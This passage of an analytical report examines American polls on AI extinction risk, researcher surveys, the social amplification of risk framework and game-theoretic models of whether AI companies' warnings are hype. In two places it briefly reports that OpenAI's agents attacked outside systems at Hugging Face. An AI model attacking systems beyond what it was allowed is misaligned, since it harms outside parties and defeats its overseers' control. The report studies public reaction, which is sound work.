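Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said such statements are marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important.

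Far fewer adults call the warnings marketing (26%) than distrust AI leaders (74% in Quinnipiac's poll). If both figures hold for the whole adult population, at least 48% of adults distrust AI leaders without calling their warnings marketing, and about a quarter or more must think the leaders are sincere and distrust them anyway. These estimates are rough because they combine two polls of different people, but the gap between 26% and 74% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

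The Politico question asked whether AI leaders' warnings were sincere or marketing, so respondents who agreed with Serazio that a warning can be both had no obvious answer. Respondents also couldn't say that the leaders are sincere but exaggerate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) calls the skeptics a loud minority and concludes that the public mostly believes what AI leaders say. The poll supports the claim that skeptics are a minority, but it doesn't show that the public believes the warnings, because people can think a speaker is sincere but wrong.

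The same poll found that 63% see at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. This group and the 26% who hear the warnings as marketing add up to 89%, so the overlap could be anything from nobody to the whole 26%. Public First asked the same people both questions and could find the overlap with one cross-tabulation.

### How the wording changes the number

Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Earlier pollsters had asked instead whether destruction was likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov put that question to 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of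 voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and only 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

| Source | Respondents | What they agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
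| The Express Tribune (Politico) | Adults, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| SmarterArticles (YouGov) | Adults, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain (The Argument) | Registered voters, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The same person could be counted in some rows and not in others without changing her mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can honestly say she is concerned, and may call the risk moderate because the stakes are so high, but she would not call extinction likely. Headlines that most Americans fear extinction and that a quarter expect it could therefore both describe the same public.

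The two "likely" polls are still 26 points apart, and both predate Coxon's resignation. YouGov offered the softer answer "somewhat likely," and some people may think humanity could be destroyed without everyone dying. The Argument also polled only registered voters. These earlier figures are too far apart to provide a firm baseline for measuring the effect of the September warnings.

Change is easier to measure when the same pollster repeats a question. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse. Americans' views of AI had already worsened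 before Coxon wrote. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In June, The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) cited a Pew Research Center poll in which only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect.

None of these questions covered fear of extinction, so it may still have risen in September. But a rise would be hard to attribute to the warnings alone, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face not long before and people were already worried about their jobs and electricity bills.

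Answers about what to do also depend on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Many of the people who told Politico they wanted a pause would probably have settled for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on September 18, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, an AP-NORC poll of adults put the figure at 64%, with 27% saying the pace was about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Opinion may have shifted in those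 weeks, or adults overall may differ from voters.

Most Americans in the CBS poll also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is what alignment warnings are about. But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing it.

### How deep the belief goes

In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought human extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two top issues, though people who really expected extinction might vote on little else. Only 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, and only 6% of all voters named it.

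Jain concludes that they don't care. But a list of two can miss people who do, because a voter worried about rent, health care and AI has to leave one out. Others may care but think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, brought up the film *Terminator*, though his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

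People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 to rate AI's risks on five levels. For society, 48.6% chose one of the top two levels, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Someone thinking of extinction could hardly rate the risk lower for themselves than for society, so many respondents presumably had misinformation or unemployment in mind, which can mainly harm other people.

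Fear doesn't stop people from using AI either. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People seem willing to let the government act for them. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters want new regulations and think the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). But these answers are a poor guide to what the same voters would give up for slower AI development, because answering a poll requires no sacrifice.

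### What researchers answer

People who believe the warnings and people who dismiss them both appeal to AI researchers' views, and each side can cite a survey. Alexander drew on the 2024 survey in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in which over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry.

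These results are compatible. AI Impacts asked for a probability, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The small figure is also partly due to how the team sorted the written answers. It used 51 categories, and the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6%. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment were separate categories that together come to up to 10.4%, though malicious use would also grow if combined with the neighboring category of misuse, at 9.9%. The survey shows that most researchers worry most about something other than extinction, but not that they think extinction is improbable.

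Researchers' probability estimates also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, but 10% when the question specified that humans had been unable to control the AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but a few words about control doubled the median. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that three of four versions produced a median of 5% and the fourth 10%, so the median was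 at least 5% however the team asked. That is a fair defense of the claim that researchers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't make 5% a measurement of the risk.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* contains further objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took a doomer's perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey never specified how extinction would happen, and that such "hyped-up notions" serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Others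 pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruists, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered that it is important to know whether most researchers share the concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

Who replies also affects the result. About 20,000 researchers received invitations to the 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven answered. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 and analyzed answers from about 4% of them. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk is an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers to almost the same question AI Impacts had asked researchers. Before the event, their median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers.

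Those surveys are also at least two years old, which is a long time in AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Concern about the pace evidently extends beyond safety campaigners.

### The expectations gap

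Whether a warning sounds like boasting depends partly on what the listener expects AI to be able to do. VandeHei and Allen wrote two days after Coxon resigned that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of its builders worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. So when a company promises to transform people's lives, many of its customers have seen little sign of it.

The journalists illustrate the gap with two imaginary people. A mid-career manager uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the hype. An Anthropic employee watches models improve all day and spends the evening with friends who do the same, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or go rogue. The employee also sees models weeks before the public does, along with early signs of what later ones will do. This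 lead may grow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable systems for internal use. Insiders therefore have better information than the manager, but their expectations aren't neutral, because they own shares in the company and have friends who agree with them.

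Coxon's warning looks exaggerated to someone who expects little of AI. A listener who gives a probability of 0.9 to AI becoming capable enough, 0.4 to control failing and 0.3 to extinction following multiplies them to get about 11%. If the manager accepts the last two numbers but puts only 0.1 on the first, he gets 1.2%, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% looks at least eight times too high. He can reach this result without distrusting anyone. But he then has to explain why a company would overstate what its product will do, and the obvious explanation is that companies always exaggerate about their products.

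Everyday experience gives some support to people who hear AI warnings as hype. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53.3% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and only 22.3% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision. 41.5% agreed that it can only do what humans tell it to do. To anyone who believes that, a developer who warns of losing control seems to be claiming powers that the product doesn't have.

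Low expectations don't rule out fear, however. Someone who gets little out of today's AI may think the danger will come later, or that AI could be deadly without being very intelligent. The public isn't simply unimpressed, either, since a slight majority in the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

The best evidence that people who expect less of AI are more likely to hear hype comes from a survey of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues asked them whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Among those who thought it wasn't, 10% named hype as their main worry and 1% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who thought it was, the figures were 2% and 5%. Doubt about AI's future may lead researchers to suspect hype, or years of inflated claims may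 have caused the doubt. Researchers employed by companies were also more likely than others to name hype, by 7% to 4%, so the suspicion is not limited to people outside industry.

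## How risk signals are amplified or dampened as they spread

Most Americans probably never read Jacob Coxon's posts. They heard about them from a news anchor, a relative or a headline, each of which left out some details and added others. In the best-known account of this process, *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause an uproar, while the public shows little interest in well-documented dangers such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. They called the strengthening of a risk signal "amplification" and its weakening "attenuation."

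### From an event to its ripples

Their main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much.

The process starts with an event or a report of a danger. People learn of it through signals such as a press release, a photograph or a rumor. They also get signals from their own experience, as when a chatbot gives them a false answer.

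Signals then pass through "amplification stations," which include the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, and friends and co-workers. A station selects a few of the signals it receives, interprets them, attaches values to them and sends on a new message. Each person who hears the message is also a station.

The filtering can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because the public was worried about them, although it knew that people were also breathing the chemical from leaded gasoline. Reporters and politicians therefore heard about the food and water from the start, but nothing about the air.

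People respond to a risk by ignoring it, protesting, demanding a law or refusing to buy a product, and their responses have further effects. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulation became stricter and reactors around the world ran less. Operators also shut reactors down and restarted them more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation, so the reaction to the accident may have increased the physical danger.

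The effects of a risk scare can spread to competitors. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25% for every producer. The effects can also spread to other technologies. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants complained "but they told us it was safe" and distrusted the experts' assurances because of an earlier dispute over fracking for gas.

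### What makes a signal stronger

The 1988 paper lists four features of information that can amplify a risk. The first is volume. Repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others. Even balanced stories have this effect because, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, it is harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The second is dispute among experts, which makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. The third is dramatization, which makes the hazard easy to picture. One example is the reports from Three Mile Island that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. The fourth is the symbolic connotations of words, so that "nuclear energy" may bring a mushroom cloud to mind.

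Coxon's warning had all four: it spread very widely, researchers disagreed about it in public, it said that AI could "kill us all," and many people already had the *Terminator* films in mind. Volume is the easiest of these to measure, but it may be a poor guide to the effect. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* includes Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread further on social media without amplifying the risk to the same degree.

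The framework also describes four mechanisms that shape how people respond to risk signals. People use mental shortcuts and their own values to judge risks they have no time to study. They take cues from their social and political groups, and their views harden once a risk becomes part of a political fight. They avoid stigmatized places and technologies, such as Love Canal, a New York State neighborhood built beside a chemical dump. They also respond to an event's signal value, meaning what it suggests about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few outside the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people think it means nobody is in control. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, killed no one but had a high signal value.

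In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who coauthored the 1988 paper, described studies in which laypeople rated 81 hazards on a range of characteristics. Many of the ratings were correlated, and two factors accounted for most of the pattern. A hazard scores high on *dread* if people feel that they can't control it, that it could kill many people at once, and that its risks and benefits fall on different people. It scores high on *unknown* if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, and slow to show its harm. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted strict regulation. Experts' judgments of risk had little to do with dread and closely tracked the number of deaths expected each year.

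Superintelligent AI fits both descriptions. Extinction is the most catastrophic harm possible, the public has no say in what the laboratories build, and the profits go to a few companies. The technology is also new, its builders can't fully explain how it works, the worst harm lies in the future, and experts have no yearly death count to rely on. But an AI chatbot that helps with email is familiar and easy to switch off, so it would presumably score much lower on both factors. A listener who hears "AI" and thinks of the chatbot will find the warning harder to take seriously than one who thinks of superintelligence.

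### One warning in four channels

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview, the model it kept from general release, shows how differently the stations can treat one signal.

Investors care about who will make or lose money. US software stocks fell after the launch, according to AllMind's *Explainer-What do we know about Anthropic’s Mythos amid rising concerns?*, which also described a possible downside for banks. Other news may have contributed, but if the announcement caused the fall, investors amplified the claim about capability, because a model that breaks software easily would hurt firms that sell software. The model may also benefit the firm that owns it, so an investor can believe the whole warning and hear it as a reason to buy Anthropic's shares.

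A regulator has to consider what happens if the claim is true and nobody prepares. AllMind reports that the White House, the Pentagon, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and British authorities all discussed the model. As the warning spread through government, the danger to banks and infrastructure became the main message, and whether Anthropic benefited from the publicity mattered less. Governments can also check a claim before passing it on, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos.

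A critic could play down the danger of Mythos by citing AISLE's finding that cheaper models recognized some of the same flaws. The critic may also amplify a different part of the story, the publicity that Anthropic gained. The critic's readers would then hear a warning about Anthropic rather than about software.

Casual users couldn't try Mythos, and the chatbots they could try were no more frightening than the week before. That experience is also a signal about AI risk, and it may outweigh the news. If they heard about Mythos at all, they probably heard a short version from somebody else, and experiments in which people pass a message along a chain show that it gets shorter and less accurate as it travels.

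Anthropic's announcement could thus be amplified for a bank supervisor and attenuated for one of the bank's customers on the same day. Kasperson and colleagues cite work showing that social media can amplify other risks for some audiences while attenuating them for others. Opinions of a product can also differ because it means different things to different people. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) give the example that an AI system that chooses what people see on social media may excite investors and worry parents about mental health.

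Most research using the framework has tracked risks and ignored benefits. The 2022 paper mentions a study of offshore wind power as one of the few to observe that people amplify and attenuate benefits too. This matters for AI because a claim like "it can hack anything" can describe either a risk or a benefit, depending on who has the model. A researcher who counts only expressions of fear would miss the investor who is impressed by the same claim.

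### What the news media pass on

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many technologists consider press coverage of AI relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots," but argues that reporters often help to hype the technology. Studies that classify large numbers of articles give some support to both views.

The tone of news coverage of AI depends on the country and the subject. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classified 498 articles about AI in companies and found 47% positive and 32% neutral. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a cautionary bias in the North American stories. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US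 dailies, also found a cautious tone, but the articles focused more on everyday uses and present effects than on speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This is some evidence that journalists dampen promotion when they ask other people for comment, although they may also consult more widely for stories that are already critical.

A newspaper can criticize AI and still make it seem unstoppable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from 2020 to 2023. The coverage more typically conveyed a sense of "open-ended technological inevitability" than plain hype. This makes it easier to hear a warning as either hype or catastrophe, because a technology that nobody can stop attracts investors and alarms almost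 everyone else.

News outlets with different politics tell their readers about different AI dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to find and sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About a fifth of the American articles covered the safety and failures of AI systems. Within that category, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind or escape control, while left-leaning ones wrote about AI that doesn't work well, such as ChatGPT with its easily broken guardrails. This contrast is based on quoted examples, though, and the outlets rated furthest right supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

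It also doesn't predict what happened in September 2026, when conservative commentators attacked the coverage of Coxon's warning. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) mocked the television networks for embracing their latest panic and noted that President Trump had called the fear of extinction a "hoax." *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) accused the media of campaigning for regulatory capture. Other critics also objected. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) argued that the industry had persuaded the press to "hyperventilate" over nonsense.

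These writers were trying to attenuate the warning, but by the framework's logic they may also have amplified it, because each added to the volume of coverage and to the dispute. A reader who follows both the networks and their critics hears that AI may kill everyone and that someone is lying about the risk. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers."

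### Three tests

Ortwin Renn and several other creators of the framework ran its first large statistical test in 1992. They examined 128 hazard events in the United States, from natural disasters to chemical accidents. For each event, they recorded the physical damage and the number of press stories, asked laypeople how they perceived it, and had a panel of experts judge its social and economic impact. Coverage was roughly proportional to damage, which is evidence against the idea that the press exaggerates minor hazards. The number of people exposed to a hazard affected perceptions more than the number it killed or injured. After the researchers accounted for damage, dread was the only perception still associated with heavier coverage.

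This suggests that the media have less power over public fear than people often assume. But the events in the study had all happened, so the researchers could look up the damage. That isn't possible for a warning of extinction, and the media may matter more when readers have nothing else to go on. The study also relied on correlations, so it can't show whether coverage caused dread or dread attracted coverage.

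*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) applied the framework to AI. The study covered 56,468 Korean news articles on generative AI, published between January 2023 and June 2024, and 68,393 reader comments, taking the ten best-liked on each article. Software sorted both sets into topics. The articles were mostly about business, robots, semiconductors and the stock market. The largest group of comments was about short selling, followed by smartphones. One reader called ChatGPT a human-made disaster and mentioned *Terminator*, but the software grouped that comment with those about cryptocurrency losses.

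Kim and Jung also compared the topics with the definitions of 22 known risks of generative AI. They turned each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculated

similarity(*A*, *B*) = (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖)

where *A* represents the risk and *B* the topic. The result is near 1 when two texts use language in similar ways and near 0 when they have little in common. Cybersecurity came first in the articles, at 0.576, and misuse came first in the comments, at 0.507. They concluded that the press and the public worry about different risks, and that the media's power to set the public's concerns was limited.

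The conclusion may be right, but the numbers give it weak support. Similarity scores reflect a text's topic, and "AI will destroy jobs" has the same topic as "AI will never destroy jobs." The study treats a score as meaningful only from 0.5 upward, but the labor market, which it describes as a risk the public amplifies, scored 0.483 in the comments. Misuse ranked first among commenters' concerns, yet it scored higher in the news, at 0.558, than in the comments. Extinction was not among the 22 risks, so the study can't show whether warnings of catastrophe grew or shrank on the way to readers. People who comment under an article are also reacting to a subject that an editor chose.

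The third test concerned AI hallucinations, which are false statements a system presents as true. *Where Risk Travels* (Yao and Xi, 2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China. Users who noticed more hallucinations tended to perceive more media hype. Those who perceived more hype tended to see AI as riskier and to be more willing to share information about it, but they were no more likely to check whether it was true. Dissatisfaction with the government, tested as a parallel route, had no direct link to perceived risk.

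In the survey, people who perceived more hype also perceived more risk, the opposite of what we would expect if hype simply canceled fear. This fits the idea that one person can hold both readings of a warning. But the survey differs from Coxon's case because it concerned media hype and false answers rather than company promotion and catastrophe. The associations between survey answers also don't show which attitude came first.

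### Amplified compared with what?

Engineers can measure a signal before and after it is amplified, and critics of the framework have long asked what the equivalent measurements would be for a risk. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the media coverage or the risk itself is amplified. The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that the word "amplification" implies that the experts' assessment is correct and everyone else's view distorts it.

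For AI, experts don't agree on a baseline level of risk. Suppose a reader finishes an article believing there is a 5% chance of extinction. That is half of Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10%, but 50 times a skeptical researcher's estimate of 0.1%. Nobody can say whether the article amplified or dampened the risk without first settling the disputed question of who is right about AI.

The framework's defenders can answer that Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, since social responses help determine how large a risk is. The reaction to the Three Mile Island accident, for example, had real costs. But the same paper set out to explain reactions to "relatively minor risks," which are minor only by the experts' measure. Later researchers, including Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett, have proposed studying how groups form views of a risk that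 other groups contest, without declaring any of those views correct.

This version can be applied to AI warnings. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. A headline that changes "could" to "will" strengthens the claim, whatever the true risk is. Researchers can measure such changes by comparing each version of a claim with the one before it, but they can't conclude from this that the public's final level of worry is too high or too low.

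In their 2022 restatement, Kasperson and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They call the framework a way of organizing evidence, "not a theory," and concede that it does not predict how society will react to a risk. A study they cite found that it helped reconstruct the public's muted response to the early opioid crisis but could not determine whether that response was appropriate. They maintain, reasonably, that a framework can be useful without making predictions. Others have applied it to Donald MacGregor's account of the Y2K computer bug and to the rise and fall of worry about genetically modified food, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* summarizes. But a case that fits the framework is little evidence for it, because the framework has terms for both risks that grow and risks that shrink.

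Its weakest point here is motive. The 1988 paper includes a table of events and the message people are likely to take from each. When regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience, the message is that "the managers are concealing the risks." Coxon's resignation doesn't fit, because Anthropic's managers weren't concealing the risk of extinction, and the company's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him. The table has no entry for a company that publicly warns that its own product is dangerous.

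The framework does cover how listeners judge a message together with its source. In its example, people believe a press release from the nuclear industry less than a statement from an independent scientist, because they doubt that the industry is impartial. But a nuclear company would normally be offering reassurance, so its interest is obvious. When an AI company raises the alarm, one listener decides that the company must be serious to speak against its own interest, and another decides that alarm is in its interest. The framework can describe the signal as growing stronger for the first listener and weaker for the second, but to explain why, it would need to include what each of them thinks the company would have said if the danger were small.

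## What a listener can infer when the speaker profits from being believed

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. A listener may be unsure what an AI company would have said about a harmless product. Probability theory shows how she should change her mind in that case, and why one warning can make her both more afraid and more suspicious.

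### A listener with two doubts

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. A wet sidewalk suggests rain, because rain makes sidewalks wet, but it suggests rain less strongly outside a shop whose owner hoses down the sidewalk every morning. For a warning, the rule is

P(danger | warning) = P(danger) × P(warning | danger) / P(warning)

where P(warning) is the overall chance of hearing the warning, whether or not there is danger.

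In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a listener is unsure whether an AI system is dangerous and whether the speaker is honest. She starts with a 0.2 probability of danger. An honest speaker warns with probability 0.9 if there is danger and 0.1 if there isn't. A promoter, who wants the technology to seem powerful, warns with probability 0.9 either way. A trusting listener gives the speaker a 0.8 chance of being honest, and a distrustful one gives 0.2. Each figure in the last two columns is the chance of danger (or no danger) multiplied by the chance of that type of speaker and the chance that such a speaker warns.

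| Case | Chance of a warning | Trusting listener | Distrustful listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, honest speaker | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| Danger, promoter | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| No danger, honest speaker | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| No danger, promoter | 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.576 |
| Total | | 0.388 | 0.772 |

After the warning, the trusting listener assigns a probability of (0.144 + 0.036) / 0.388 = 0.46 to danger and (0.144 + 0.064) / 0.388 = 0.54 to honesty. For the distrustful listener, the same calculations give 0.23 and 0.07, respectively.

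The warning makes both listeners more afraid, because the speaker may be honest and honest speakers warn much more often when there is danger. It also makes them trust the speaker less, because both thought danger unlikely to begin with and so expected an honest speaker to warn only 26% of the time and a promoter 90%. A rational person can therefore hear the same warning as both hype and a sign of catastrophe, and the trusting listener ends up near the middle on both.

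Suppose the trusting listener then finds out which type the speaker was. If he was honest, she should put the probability of danger at 0.69. If he was a promoter, she should go back to 0.2 rather than to zero, because learning that a warning was marketing removes a reason for worry but isn't evidence of safety.

The fall in trust depends on promoters being very willing to warn, whereas in most industries they reassure people. If a promoter would warn with a probability of only 0.1, the distrustful listener's estimates of both danger and honesty would rise from 0.2 to 0.39. Much of the argument over whether AI warnings are hype is about how often a company with a harmless product would claim that the product might kill people.

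### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to Rayco, a company with a demanding job for an able person and an easier one for anybody else. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so Rayco can just ask her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will say she is able either way, and Rayco learns nothing from her answer. A promoter who profits from being believed, whether or not the claim is true, has the same incentive as Sally in the second case.

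Many speakers want to exaggerate, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker can still inform a listener, though only roughly. In a simple version of the model, the danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, the listener considers every level equally likely, and a developer always wants her to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. The listener can't take a precise figure at face value, because the developer would add 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the developer would add 0.2.

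But the developer can credibly say "low" or "high," with the boundary at 0.3. A listener who hears "low" assumes the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "high" assumes 0.65. A developer who privately estimates 0.2 would like her to believe 0.3. Saying "low" leaves her 0.15 below that target and saying "high" puts her 0.35 above it, so the developer truthfully says "low." A speaker can convey finer distinctions when the two sides' interests are closer. If this developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the listener would learn nothing even from "low" or "high." A listener can thus learn that a risk is substantial from a speaker who profits from being believed, without believing the stated percentage.

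Listeners can also get stuck ignoring a speaker. The speaker then has no reason to choose words carefully, which gives listeners no reason to start paying attention. Game theorists call this "babbling," and it is always a stable outcome of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd when both sides want the same thing, because people normally start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it.

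*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the listener can verify a statement, so the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. The UK's AI Security Institute made Anthropic's claim about hacking partly verifiable by testing Claude Mythos. The claim that a future system could kill everyone is still cheap talk, whatever the speaker's motive.

### Paying to be believed

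A speaker who can't prove a claim can still spend money, time or effort to back it up. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½, counting time and effort as well as money.

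Getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs the less productive workers *y*\* and the more productive ones *y*\*/2. If the employer sets *y*\* between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers will study, and the employer can tell the groups apart even if the courses teach nobody anything. This works because the cost differs between the groups. If it were the same for everyone, all the workers would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, however expensive it was.

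An insider who resigns over safety may send a costly signal. Resigning means giving up a salary and perhaps shares, but it should be easier for someone who believes in the danger and would feel guilty about staying. Spence includes psychic costs among the costs of signaling, and he notes that people can send a signal without thinking of themselves as signaling.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an honest speaker resigns with probability 0.3 if there is danger and 0.03 if there isn't, while a promoter resigns with probability 0.01 either way. After a resignation, the distrustful listener, who hardly reacted to the spoken warning, raises the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.55 and the probability that the speaker is honest from 0.2 to 0.68. The trusting listener reaches 0.70 for danger and 0.97 for honesty. Fear and trust now rise together because promoters rarely resign.

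A resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity when the person profits from it. If they leave for a better job at a rival, or keep shares that a frightening story might lift, someone who was only hyping AI could afford to do the same. Coxon's case is mixed because he kept his stake in OpenAI.

The calculation also assumes that the listener had this speaker in mind beforehand, but reporters cover whoever resigns. Imagine a company with 200 honest researchers who each decide independently whether to leave. About 60 would leave if there were danger and about 6 if there weren't, but the chance that at least one leaves is over 99% in both cases. The listener therefore learns almost nothing about the danger from a headline that somebody has resigned, but would learn a lot from the number of resignations.

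### One message, two audiences

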